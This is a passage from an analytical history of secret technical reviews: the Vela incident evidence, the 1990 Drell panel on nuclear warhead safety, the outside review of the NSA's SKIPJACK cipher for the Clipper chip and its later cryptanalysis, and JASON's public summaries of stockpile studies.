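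In a companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) examined evidence that did not come from the satellite. A University of Tennessee laboratory was receiving animal thyroids from south-eastern Australia for routine radiation monitoring. In October and November 1979, sheep thyroids from the region contained iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear fission. An earlier Australian shipment had shown nothing abnormal, and a New Zealand institute reported fallout in rainwater but withdrew the claim after finding that its samples were contaminated. The iodine is still hard to explain by a meteoroid hitting a satellite. The underwater sound is weaker evidence to outsiders, because the Navy has never published its report and De Geer and Wright had to reconstruct the findings from other documents.

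In a later account that the Wilson Center (2019) put online, Garwin pointed out that analysts had located the flash mainly by ruling out areas where other satellites were watching and detected nothing. That left the whole South Atlantic, so the flash's location is too uncertain to confirm that the sound and the light came from the same place. This somewhat weakens the case for a test but does not explain the iodine.

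Wright and De Geer concede that the signal could be a statistical oddity, and Burr and Cohen, who also favour a nuclear test as the explanation, call the debate "somewhat inconclusive". A test now looks like the more likely explanation. The panel had good reason to be puzzled by the second pulse, but it had too little evidence about the satellite's condition to conclude that the signal was "probably not" from a test.

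### The 1990 review of warhead safety

The press covered the warhead problems before Drell's panel reported. In May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials admitted to the Senate Armed Services Committee that several types of warhead had defects that could cause them to burst open and scatter radioactive debris. The officials insisted that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories cast doubt on that claim.

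The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked Drell, former Livermore director John Foster, and Berkeley physicist Charles Townes for an independent review. The three were to decide for themselves what they needed to examine, and the Secretary of Energy promised his department's full cooperation. The House committee published the public version of their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, in December 1990.

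The panel explained the main hazards in terms a reader without a clearance could follow. A warhead contains ordinary chemical explosive packed around plutonium. If the explosive goes off in a crash or fire, it can scatter the plutonium even without a nuclear explosion, some of it as particles fine enough to inhale. The panel estimated that such a detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, compared with about one square kilometre if the warhead only burned. Conventional high explosive can detonate on an impact at about 100 miles per hour, while a newer "insensitive" kind needs about 1,200. But insensitive explosive holds only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it makes a warhead heavier and bulkier. Only a quarter of the stockpile had it at the beginning of 1990.

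Another hazard was that an accident might send electricity to the detonators. Modern warheads had two "strong links", switches that stay open until the weapon receives a code and senses the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that each would fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is below one in a million, the official standard set in 1968. A "weak link" was designed to break in a fire before the strong links could fail. About half the stockpile had this system.

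The warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried, did not have it. Crews kept the missiles loaded on bombers ready to take off. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another plane crashing into a loaded bomber, might have spread plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. Specialists had warned of the danger repeatedly since 1974. The Secretary of Defense took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the problem became public and six months before Drell's panel reported.

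The panel's most awkward finding concerned the Trident II, a new submarine missile that the Navy was just beginning to equip with W88 warheads. To save space, designers had placed the warheads around the third-stage rocket motor instead of above it. The motor used a propellant that could detonate, and the warheads used conventional explosive rather than a less sensitive type. If the motor blew up while a crew was loading the missile, fragments might strike the warheads and set them off. The Navy had accepted this in 1983 so that the missile could carry eight warheads to its full range. According to the panel, insensitive explosive would have meant one warhead fewer, somewhat smaller explosions or about 10 per cent less range, and a safer third-stage propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent.

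Drell, Foster and Townes wrote that nobody had the data to estimate the risk credibly. They asked for a national review of whether to continue production, but did not recommend a redesign. They noted that crews could avoid the loading hazard by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube.

### What the public could check and what changed

The panel kept its assessments of individual weapons in a secret section. The public text reported that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than designers had believed. This finding depends heavily on the secret section. The public text did not say which warheads were affected or how much greater the risk was, so outsiders could not check the finding. The panel explained the Trident trade-offs well, however. A member of Congress could compare a 4 per cent loss of range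 with the risk of a loading accident without knowing how the W88 worked.

The panel also acknowledged limits to the safety standards, writing that no programme of tests could confirm a risk as low as one in a million for every possible accident. It wanted the departments to show that a weapon was safe instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. It objected that the military service using a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety. It proposed separate "red teams" to look for flaws, which could take unresolved disputes to the two Secretaries.

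Congress also sought advice from Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore. Safety had become an argument in the debate over a nuclear test ban, because laboratories might need tests to develop safer warheads. In July 1990 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kidder five questions. Kidder replied in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the nuclear safety record was "perfect", since no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. Drell's panel agreed about the record but warned against relying on luck. Kidder went further than the panel in public in 1991, when *Nuclear warhead safety* reprinted his grade sheet for the safety of the American stockpile. This gave outsiders a second expert opinion to compare with the panel's.

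The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved by the mid-1990s, partly by retiring older weapons. The group campaigned against nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to flatter the departments. Its account does not show how much the panel contributed, because the end of the Cold War was already shrinking the stockpile.

Drell's panel had an easier job than Ruina's in one respect, because the committees that commissioned it did not build or operate the weapons, and learning of problems helped them oversee the departments that did. Ruina's sponsor, Press, worked for a president who would have had to act on a confirmed test. The two cases are too different to prove that the choice of sponsor decided the findings, but an agency that would be harmed by one of the possible answers is a poor choice to appoint the panel and control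 how much of the dissent the public sees.

Outsiders, however, had a better chance of checking Ruina's panel than the one on warhead safety. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that no government fully controls, and a university laboratory was already collecting sheep thyroids, which can hold such traces. Nobody without access to the weapons could test how a W88 would behave next to an exploding rocket motor. Even Kidder, whose grades gave the public its second opinion, worked at a laboratory that designed warheads.

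## 1993 to 1998: outside cryptographers certify a secret cipher

In July 1993 five experts from outside the government vouched for SKIPJACK, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Five years later the government published the design, so cryptographers anywhere could check whether the five had been right, a test that Drell's panel on warhead safety never faced.

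### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published federal cipher. The Justice Department feared such devices would make wiretaps useless. According to the computing society ACM (1994), AT&T withdrew the DES version after the government approached it, and instead used a government chip called Clipper in some of its telephones. The White House had announced Clipper on 16 April 1993 as a voluntary way to protect calls while still allowing police to listen in.

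Two Clipper telephones began a call by agreeing on a session key, a secret number used only for that call, and then encrypted the call with SKIPJACK. Each chip also sent a short block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained the chip's identification number and a copy of the session key encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. The government kept a copy of every chip's unique key, split between two federal agencies. Officials with legal authority for a wiretap could read the identification number, collect both halves of the chip's key, and use them to recover the session key and decrypt the call. The government called this arrangement key escrow.

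Officials kept SKIPJACK secret for two reasons. Anyone who knew the design could build a device that worked with Clipper telephones but did not give the police access. The cipher also used techniques that protected classified information, and the NSA did not want foreign governments to learn them.

Many people distrusted the cipher because the NSA had designed it. They suspected a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the agency read calls without the escrowed keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that formally proposed Clipper, answered that a trap door would be unnecessary because officials could get the keys with a court order. But a trap door would have let the NSA read calls without one. A coalition of about 40 companies and organisations, including AT&T, sent the White House 118 questions. One, according to a column in Communications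 of the ACM (1993), was why the public should trust a cipher that nobody could test privately.

### Five weeks with the NSA

The White House had promised that "respected experts from outside the government" would examine the cipher and report publicly. NIST invited 11 people, on condition that they obtain security clearances and discuss their findings in public without revealing how SKIPJACK worked. Six declined, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993). The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

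They first met from 21 to 23 June at a computing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had once managed JASON. SKIPJACK's designer explained the whole cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described its attempts to break it. The reviewers then worked separately for almost four weeks and met again from 19 to 21 July. They published their conclusions on 28 July in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), and wrote that NSA staff had been forthcoming with everything they asked for.

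Brickell specified a set of tests, and Denning refined and ran them on a supercomputer at the NSA, with programming help from the agency's staff and suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor. Encrypted text should look random to anyone without the key, and the tests found no correlation between SKIPJACK's output and either the key or the original message. Denning also examined differential cryptanalysis, in which an analyst encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way and looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. She concluded that this attack would take at least as long as trying every key. The reviewers checked for two weaknesses known from DES, keys that give poor protection and a symmetry that halves the work of searching for a key, and found neither. Kent compared SKIPJACK with other NSA ciphers he already knew.

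The reviewers thought a full evaluation would take "many man-years of effort", and instead concentrated on how the NSA had designed and evaluated the cipher. They reported that dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break it, many for at least a year, and quoted the head of the evaluation team as believing that only brute force would succeed. Their confidence came partly from their own tests and partly from the NSA's description of its work, which they had no time to repeat.

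They concluded that there was "no significant risk" of anyone breaking SKIPJACK by exhaustive search, which means trying every possible key, in the next 30 to 40 years. They also found no significant risk that a faster method would break it, and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret.

A reader without a clearance could check the reasoning behind the first conclusion, because it depended on the length of the key. SKIPJACK's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES were 56, so SKIPJACK had 2^24 times as many. Brickell and his colleagues assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. The cost of searching SKIPJACK's keys would then fall to the 1993 cost of searching DES keys after

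24 × 1.5 = 36 years

The arithmetic is right, but it does not support an assurance for 30 to 40 years. The reviewers never gave a price for breaking DES in 1993, relying instead on the fact that nobody had shown it could be done. They did describe a hypothetical machine that could try every SKIPJACK key in a year, built from 1.2 billion very fast chips costing a dollar each. If such chips had first become available in 2003 and costs had then halved every 18 months, the machine would have cost about $1.2 million by 2018, 25 years after the report, which many governments and companies could have paid.

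### Complaints about the panel

Critics objected to the panel's membership and its task. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security sold competing encryption, told Gomes that the reviewers would see only a portion of Clipper and that there were "a million other places" to intercept messages. An unsigned message on the Interesting People mailing list questioned whether any of the five was a cryptanalyst, someone who breaks ciphers rather than designing them. NIST had picked the candidates itself, and Maher had an obvious conflict of interest because he was working on the chip's use in AT&T's telephone during the review. AT&T was the first company to commit to using Clipper.

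The interim report disclosed Maher's work but did not defend NIST's choice of reviewers. It agreed with the complaint about scope. Brickell and his colleagues wrote that the security of a call depended on the whole system, including the escrowed keys and the access field, and that they would cover these in a final report once the government had finished designing them. Their tests partly answered the question about cryptanalysts, since Denning had looked for a way to break the cipher. Two of the reviewers later sat on ACM's panel, which acknowledged that the review had been limited in scope and too short for a complete investigation.

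Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that campaigned against Clipper, asked NIST for the panel's documents. The group's lawyer described NIST's answer in Sobel (1993), *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"*. NIST said it had convened the panel so that experts could "satisfy themselves" about the cipher and so encourage the market to accept it, not to advise the government. On this reasoning, the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply, and the panel did not have to open its meetings or records. NIST added that it had no records of what the reviewers had been given, and that any such records would be at the NSA. The public could read the panel's verdict but not the material it was based on.

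### Publication and the 31-round attack

The government declassified SKIPJACK on 24 June 1998, and NIST put the design on its website. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues posted their first analysis the next day in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). By 2 July they could break a version that left out three of SKIPJACK's 320 XOR operations, each of which combines two strings of bits. An ordinary personal computer could find that version's key in seconds. This did not show that the real SKIPJACK was weak, because small changes to a sound cipher can weaken it that much.

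The same researchers had more success with versions with fewer rounds. A round is one pass through a cipher's basic scrambling procedure. SKIPJACK divides a 64-bit block of the message into four 16-bit words. In each round it scrambles one word using part of the key and mixes it with another word. An analyst could easily undo a single round, but the cipher has 32, and each spreads the effects of the earlier ones further through the block. Cryptographers often measure an attack by how many rounds it can defeat.

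Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (1999) broke a 31-round version of Skipjack in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*. Ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences between encrypted messages that appear unusually often, but they looked for differences that could never appear. If two blocks entering round 5 differ only in their second word, after 24 rounds they cannot differ only in their first word, whatever the key. An attacker can therefore try a possible key, work inwards from the original and encrypted messages, and discard the key if it leads to that impossible combination.

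This attack would be impractical. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) explained in the journal version that it takes about 2^78 encryptions, a quarter of the number needed to try all 2^80 keys. It also needs about two million terabytes of memory and 17 billion or 2 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, depending on which end of the cipher loses a round.

Against the full cipher, the attack is slower than trying every key. In the 31-round version, each useful pair of messages eliminates about four billion keys. Restoring the last round cuts that to about 65,000, but the attacker still has to do billions of scrambling steps to find them. Eliminating a key this way takes at least as much computing as 2,000 encryptions, while trying the key takes one.

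In 2005, after seven years of public analysis, a table compiled by Biham and his colleagues listed only one attack on all 32 rounds, a method that works on any cipher and requires 2^80 steps of preparation. The reviewers' second and third conclusions therefore still held after the cipher was published. SKIPJACK is nevertheless obsolete. NIST no longer approves it for encrypting new data and now requires longer keys.

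### A verdict without a margin

SKIPJACK's security margin was about as small as it could be when measured in rounds, but much larger when measured in computing power, since breaking even the 31-round version would have taken an impractical amount of computation. The reviewers wrote "no significant risk" without specifying which kind of margin they had in mind or how large it was.

Denning tested SKIPJACK against differential cryptanalysis as the field understood it in 1993, so the thin margin does not show that she was careless. Cryptographers had used impossible events before, including against the German Enigma machine, but Biham and his colleagues wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a general method for ciphers of many rounds. They added that designers usually tried to prove that no difference was too likely, and that the new attack gave them reason to worry about differences that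 were too unlikely as well. The reviewers' verdict covered the methods that they and the NSA knew about, and its public wording should have included that condition.

They could also have stated how many rounds the best known attack defeated. The interim report had already disclosed that SKIPJACK had 32 rounds, so the number would have revealed little about the design. It might have revealed how good the NSA was at breaking ciphers, and the agency could have refused for that reason alone. But it would have let outsiders judge in 1993 how much progress in cryptanalysis the cipher could withstand. JASON's 2019 letter on plutonium pits also lacked a figure for the safety margin.

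### The part nobody certified

The Commerce Department approved Clipper's system as a voluntary federal standard on 4 February 1994, when only the interim report was available. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the access field in some circumstances. The flaw did not affect SKIPJACK itself, but the government had built the system around the access that the field was meant to provide.

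On the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for advocates of encryption, one member called Denning's evaluation worthless because her team had not found the flaw. Sinclair (1994) replied that he understood she had examined only the cipher. That is a fair defence of the interim report, which stated its limits clearly. But the reviewers had been briefed on the access field in June 1993 and had promised to evaluate it. Bill Stewart, another member of the list, wrote in June 1994 that Denning had told him in March to expect the final report soon. The final report seems never to have appeared. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites only the interim report.

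The reviewers were right that SKIPJACK had no known shortcut, but that finding was not enough for the Commerce Department, which was deciding whether to adopt a whole system and also needed to know whether the access field worked. Stewart thought the panel had described "how strong the strong part" of Clipper was, and had made it politically easier for NIST to present the whole system as endorsed by experts. The reviewers could have reduced that risk by withholding their verdict on the cipher until they had examined the rest of the system, although the public would then have waited longer for any independent opinion.

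The certification also failed to attract many buyers. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephones, according to the National Research Council, and some of those models did not contain Clipper. Government customers were the main buyers of the Clipper-only version. A finding that SKIPJACK was strong could not satisfy people who objected to the government holding their keys. In an August 1993 message, days after the interim report, Stewart accepted that the cipher was probably secure, since the NSA needed people to trust it, but he called key escrow "major sleight of hand".

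## 1995 to 2016: JASON's public summaries of secret warhead studies

After the United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, officials had to judge its aging stockpile without nuclear tests, and they repeatedly asked JASON to check their work. Unlike SKIPJACK, a warhead design could not be published to settle doubts, so the public knew JASON's findings mainly from short unclassified summaries. Legislators and campaigners quoted these summaries in arguments about test bans and new weapons. In 2010 the directors of the three weapons laboratories objected to how one summary presented JASON's findings.

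### The 1995 study of small nuclear tests

By 1995 the Clinton administration wanted a treaty to ban nuclear tests, but some people in the government and Congress wanted to keep testing at yields of several hundred tons. They argued that the country needed such tests to stay confident in its weapons. The Department of Energy asked JASON how useful tests at different yields would be for maintaining that confidence.

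Sidney Drell, who had led the 1990 review of warhead safety, chaired the study. Garwin (1995), one of the study's 14 authors, writes in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* that Drell recruited four people with long careers at the weapons laboratories. Two had designed primaries, the first stages of warheads, and one had designed second stages. The fourth had run the engineering of the non-nuclear parts at Sandia, the third laboratory. Recruiting them made the panel less independent of the laboratories, but also harder for the laboratories to dismiss as uninformed.

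In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) concluded that the United States could have "high confidence" in the weapons it planned to keep. They drew on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types. For each type, they examined the performance margin, which is the difference between the lowest yield they expected from the primary and the lowest yield it needed. They judged all the margins adequate and found ways to increase them, such as more frequently replacing the tritium gas that boosts the primary's yield.

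The panel then considered what each size of test could measure. A test of up to 500 tons would show whether the boost gas ignited, which would help if the laboratories later had to rebuild a primary with new parts. But the laboratories would then have to test the rebuilt weapons, so testing could never stop, and the treaty would limit tests instead of banning them. Tests of up to 100 tons would cover only the process before boosting, and could mislead. The smallest tests, with a yield below four pounds of TNT, would require such drastic changes to the primary that they would reveal little about the real weapon. If a serious fault appeared, proving the repair might take a test of more than 10 kilotons, and the United States could withdraw from the treaty to conduct it.

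A reader without a clearance could follow this argument, because it did not depend on the margin of any particular warhead. Drell and his colleagues stated the conditions under which their findings were consistent with a permanent test ban. They assumed that the country would design no new nuclear weapons, and they required steady funding for monitoring and replacing parts. They also warned that small changes in replacement parts might eventually reduce confidence in the warheads.

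The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* objected that Drell's 1990 panel had reached the opposite conclusion about testing. But the 1990 panel was looking for ways to make warheads safer, which might mean redesigning them, while the 1995 panel asked whether existing designs would keep working.

The summary became public by accident. Drell had briefed senior officials and given them copies, but the Department of Energy had not cleared the text for release. During a debate on 4 August 1995, a senator read an excerpt to support spending $50 million on the smallest kind of test. Garwin thought the excerpt was taken out of context. The department then gave the full summary to another senator, and it became public the same day.

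A week later President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, whatever their yield. Garwin credited the technical debate within the government, in which he had taken part, for the decision. The timing makes it plausible that JASON influenced Clinton, but Drell's private briefings probably mattered more than a document that had been public for only a week. Clinton also had diplomatic reasons, since France had endorsed such a ban the day before.

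### The 2006 study of plutonium pits

The NNSA needed to know how long pits last so it could decide how soon to make new ones. Los Alamos and Livermore prepared estimates, and JASON reviewed them. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, took some credit for the review because it had asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to write the requirement for an independent review into law.

*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) explained much of the physics publicly. The laboratories had re-examined past nuclear tests of pits of various ages, run computer simulations, and experimented on old plutonium. They had also aged samples artificially by adding plutonium-238, which decays quickly.

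One concern was void swelling, in which radiation damage opens cavities in a metal and makes it expand. Radiation knocks atoms out of place, leaving gaps, and the displaced atoms squeeze in among their neighbours. In metals that swell, each displaced atom expands the material more than each gap shrinks it. Calculations for the plutonium alloy in pits gave the opposite result, and the laboratories had found no swelling in naturally or artificially aged samples. Metallurgists outside the government could check this reasoning.

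They could not check the lifetimes, because a pit's lifetime depends on its warhead as well as on the metal. To certify a warhead each year, the laboratories must show that its margin M exceeds the total uncertainty U. JASON defined the lifetime T as the age at which the two become equal. In the simplest case, aging reduces the margin by a known amount S each year and the uncertainty does not change, so

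T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. Suppose that the uncertainty is 10 units and aging removes 0.05 units of margin a year. (These numbers are invented.) A primary that starts with a margin of 20 would last 200 years, while one that starts with 12 would last 40, even though the plutonium ages identically in both. If the true uncertainty were 11, the second lifetime would fall to 20 years.

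JASON therefore considered managing margins more important than plutonium aging. Its main public finding was that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years as regards aging of plutonium". It said there were clear remedies for the other types, but the public text did not identify those types or give their lifetimes. The laboratories' own minimum for most pits was 85 years, according to an announcement reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2006), a nuclear policy blog.

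The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the finding weakened the case for developing any new nuclear weapon. It did weaken one argument, that the pits were wearing out, but the NNSA pointed out that explosives also age, metal parts corrode, and inspectors may find other defects. JASON said that tests of plutonium's strength had not reproduced the conditions inside an imploding pit, and asked for more experiments. In a 2019 letter, it complained that such work had received too little priority.

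### The 2007 review of a replacement warhead

The NNSA also argued for new warheads on the grounds that each replacement of worn parts introduced slight changes, which might add up over the years until a weapon no longer worked as designed. It proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the laboratories would have to certify without a nuclear test. Certification is a formal judgement that a warhead meets its requirements with acceptable confidence.

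JASON reviewed the first design, WR1, in 2007. A news story, *Report reviews warhead design* (2007), quoted the finding in JASON's summary that "certification is not yet assured". *JASON Questions RRW* (Lewis, 2007) published more of the text. JASON wanted a way to measure how closely WR1 resembled tested designs. It also wanted further experiments so that computer models could predict when the weapon would fail as well as how it would perform.

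The NNSA's press release was much more positive. In it, the agency said JASON had concluded that the NNSA's approach, with technical improvements and more peer review, could show that WR1 was certifiable without a test. Lewis replied that the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937, would also have been fine with enough enhancements. The release omitted JASON's finding that the existing plan was insufficient, though it did not strictly contradict JASON, which had not ruled out certification.

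### The 2009 study of life extension

In February 2008 the House Armed Services Committee asked for a review of the alternative, the life extension programmes that kept existing warheads in service. The NNSA described three approaches: refurbishment, which replaces worn parts with nearly identical ones or with parts that fit and function in the same way; reuse, which takes surplus nuclear components from other types of warhead; and replacement, which introduces modern designs. According to Collina's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*, the programmes had mostly refurbished non-nuclear parts and had never altered a primary.

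JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) rejected the argument for replacement that the NNSA had made two years earlier. JASON found "no evidence" that changes from aging and past life extensions had increased the risk to certification of deployed warheads, and that the lifetimes of existing warheads "could be extended for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence", by methods similar to those already in use.

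In the same four-page summary, JASON warned that surveillance, the regular inspection of weapons for faults, was "becoming inadequate", and that unstable programmes threatened the expertise on which every option depended. JASON also wrote that the NNSA would need reuse or replacement to build surety features (safety, security and controls against unauthorised use) into the nuclear part of a missile warhead with the technologies proposed so far.

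The summary came out on 19 November 2009. Kristensen and Oelrich (2009), in *JASON and Replacement Warheads*, called the study an "unambiguous rejection" of claims that the country needed new warheads for reliability. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists went further, saying in Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades* (2009) that the United States could maintain its weapons "indefinitely" by continuing what it was already doing. JASON had written "decades" and said that surveillance needed to change.

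The NNSA endorsed JASON's recommendations but complained that some findings in the summary gave "a different perspective" when read without the classified report. It did not publicly name the findings or the missing context. Congressional staff told Collina that the agency meant problems that might come to light once surveillance improved. If so, the context was already partly public, because JASON had written in the summary that surveillance was becoming inadequate.

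### The laboratory directors' letters

On 9 December 2009 Representative Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that had requested the study, asked the three laboratory directors for their views. They replied in January 2010. Turner released the letters on 25 March, before a hearing on the nuclear budget and less than two weeks before the Obama administration published its nuclear policy.

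Thomas Hunter, the director of Sandia, made the most specific objection. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, such as their electronics. Hunter (2010), in *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*, argued that JASON had studied the nuclear explosive package but had written as if its findings covered whole warheads. He did not think the finding about accumulated changes applied to non-nuclear parts, where aging and design changes could reduce confidence and eventually affect the performance of the whole warhead.

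A footnote in JASON's summary supports Hunter's complaint about the wording. It defined "warhead" as the nuclear explosive package together with "associated non-nuclear components", so the public findings were worded to cover Sandia's parts, but the summary gave no evidence specifically about them. Sandia would benefit from orders for new components, but the Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010), which was hostile to the other two letters, accepted Hunter's as a straightforward clarification.

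Hunter also questioned what certification showed. JASON had disclosed that officials had modified the military requirements for some warheads, and attributed the changes to a better understanding of the weapons' original performance. Hunter called this relaxing the requirements to fit existing performance, and he did not think it could continue indefinitely. A warhead can remain certified because it still works as well as ever or because officials have lowered the standard, and the summary's finding about "risk to certification" does not distinguish these cases.

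The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore objected more generally. Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* reports that Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos agreed "in general" with JASON but believed that people had misinterpreted some findings, especially as the summary presented them. George Miller of Livermore thought that the findings, without the fuller classified discussion, understated "the challenges and risks". All three directors shared JASON's concern about surveillance and unstable programmes.

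Turner's press release said the directors had made a stronger claim, that current approaches could not sustain the weapons for decades. In support, it quoted only the words "the available mitigation actions… are reaching their limits". The passages that Turner and Lugo published did not identify any deployed nuclear package in which accumulated changes had increased the risk.

In reply, the Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* argued that none of the letters contradicted JASON's fundamental finding that existing methods could extend warhead lifetimes for decades. In the association's view, none of the directors thought confidence in the stockpile required new warhead designs or nuclear tests. It suspected the directors wanted more money for their laboratories, and noted that the administration had since proposed a budget increase of about 10 per cent.

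The Los Alamos Study Group also suspected a budget motive but read the letters differently. It thought the Los Alamos and Livermore directors were in effect demanding new kinds of warhead. According to the group, Anastasio wanted less sensitive explosives in every primary, security features inside the nuclear components, and much larger margins. These changes might well require new components, but wanting them is not evidence that existing warheads would stop working, so the group was right to separate what the directors wanted from what they knew about reliability.

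The Arms Control Association made a good case about the nuclear explosive package, which had been at the centre of the argument over replacement warheads. But it was too quick to dismiss Hunter, who wrote that Sandia did not believe the stockpile could last for decades unless modern non-nuclear parts replaced old ones. Whether Hunter contradicted JASON's finding depends on what JASON meant by "approaches similar" to past life extensions, which the public summary did not make clear. The two views may be compatible if the phrase includes installing modern electronics that do the same job, but not if it means using nearly identical parts.

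The administration's April 2010 policy ruled out further nuclear tests but allowed refurbishment, reuse and replacement of nuclear components based on tested designs. The three directors said jointly that this would let them manage the stockpile with "an acceptable level of risk". Anastasio told a Senate hearing in July that he would have preferred no restrictions but had enough flexibility, according to Physics Today's *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work*. Some readers of JASON's study had hoped it would end the possibility of replacement. It did not, but the directors accepted a policy without tests.

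### A missing summary and a late one

The public may have received nothing from a later study of surety features. In 2011 Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Extensive B61 Life Extension Serves Lab's Self-Interest More than Weapon's Mission* reported that JASON had finished the classified study early that year and that it had no unclassified summary. JASON reportedly worried that some of the NNSA's proposed features might make weapons less reliable. The author heard this from anonymous congressional staff and could not verify it. If the report was accurate, the public could not read JASON's reservations while Congress was considering whether to fund such features in the B61 bomb.

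The NNSA released a summary of JASON's next broad review of the stockpile only after a long delay. Congress had required the study, which examined the NNSA's "3+2" plan to have three types of nuclear package for missiles and two types of weapon for aircraft. Each missile package would fit both the Navy's submarine missiles and the Air Force's land-based ones.

In *Technical Considerations for the Evolving U.S. Nuclear-Weapons Stockpile* (2015), JASON was sceptical about sharing components in this way. It knew of no "compelling analysis" of the net effect on cost, schedule or risk. Three packages, each in a Navy and an Air Force version, would make six assemblies, each needing its own flight tests. A shared part might also have to be a compromise between the needs of two missiles. JASON accepted that sharing could work, as it had for parts of the fuzes of two existing warheads, but thought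 each case needed its own analysis.

Sharing also increases the damage that one hidden flaw can do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one type of warhead has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would disable every copy. If the country also deploys a second type with a 20 per cent chance of a separate flaw, the chance of losing both is

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

or 2 per cent. The second type helps even though it is less reliable, as JASON found in its own simplified analysis. But that calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, and a fault in a shared part could disable both types.

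JASON recommended starting studies of these trade-offs "as soon as possible". Its summary is dated 15 January 2015, but the NNSA posted it more than 16 months later, on 1 June 2016, according to *JASON Critiques the 3+2 Nuclear Stockpile Plan* (Young, 2016). Until then, outside experts could not use it to press for the studies.

| Study | Public finding | Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995: small nuclear tests | Confidence in the stockpile was consistent with a permanent test ban | Heritage Foundation: Drell's 1990 panel had supported testing | Clinton sought a ban on all nuclear explosions |
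| 2006: pits | Plutonium in most primary types would last at least 100 years | NNSA: other parts also age | Critics used the finding against new warheads |
| 2007: replacement warhead | Certification was "not yet assured" | NNSA: an improved version of its approach could succeed | House committee requested a study of life extension |
| 2009: life extension | Existing methods could extend warhead lifetimes for decades | Hunter: JASON had not properly considered non-nuclear parts | 2010 policy ruled out tests but allowed some replacement |
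| 2011: surety features (unconfirmed) | None published | None public | Unknown |
| 2015: "3+2" plan | No compelling analysis of the net effect of shared parts | None public before release | NNSA posted the summary in June 2016 |

### What the 2009 sentence left out

The 2009 sentence about extending lifetimes "for decades" was easy to quote and misread. It referred to warheads, although Hunter said that JASON had concentrated on their nuclear packages. A newspaper could quote it accurately but omit the need for better surveillance and stable expertise, which appeared elsewhere in the summary. The sentence also did not indicate how much confidence the laboratories had in each warhead to begin with.

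Secrecy does not explain all of these omissions. JASON could have written that the NNSA could extend the lives of today's nuclear explosive packages for decades if it repaired its surveillance programme and kept its experts. This would have disclosed nothing new, since the summary already discussed surveillance and expertise. JASON defined the scope more carefully in its 2015 summary, where it distinguished a warhead from its nuclear package in the main text and stated which designs it had assumed.

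The margins are harder to publish, because an adversary could use figures for each warhead to learn which ones are weakest. Something less precise might still have helped. In 2006 JASON could have said how many types of primary had minimum lifetimes of 100 years or less, so that readers knew whether "most" meant all but one or barely half. The NNSA might have objected even to that, because the stockpile had so few types that a count could help someone guess which ones had the shorter lifetimes.

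## 2002 to 2021: disputes over JASON's members and contract

JASON could review warheads or anything else only while a government office held a contract with the group, and until 2019 that was always a Pentagon office. The office in charge withdrew twice, in 2002 because JASON refused to admit three people the office had chosen, and in 2019 because, the office said, it needed only one study. Both withdrawals endangered JASON's work for every other agency that used it. Another office took over as sponsor each time, and after the second dispute Congress passed a law to keep the arrangement going.

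### DARPA's three candidates

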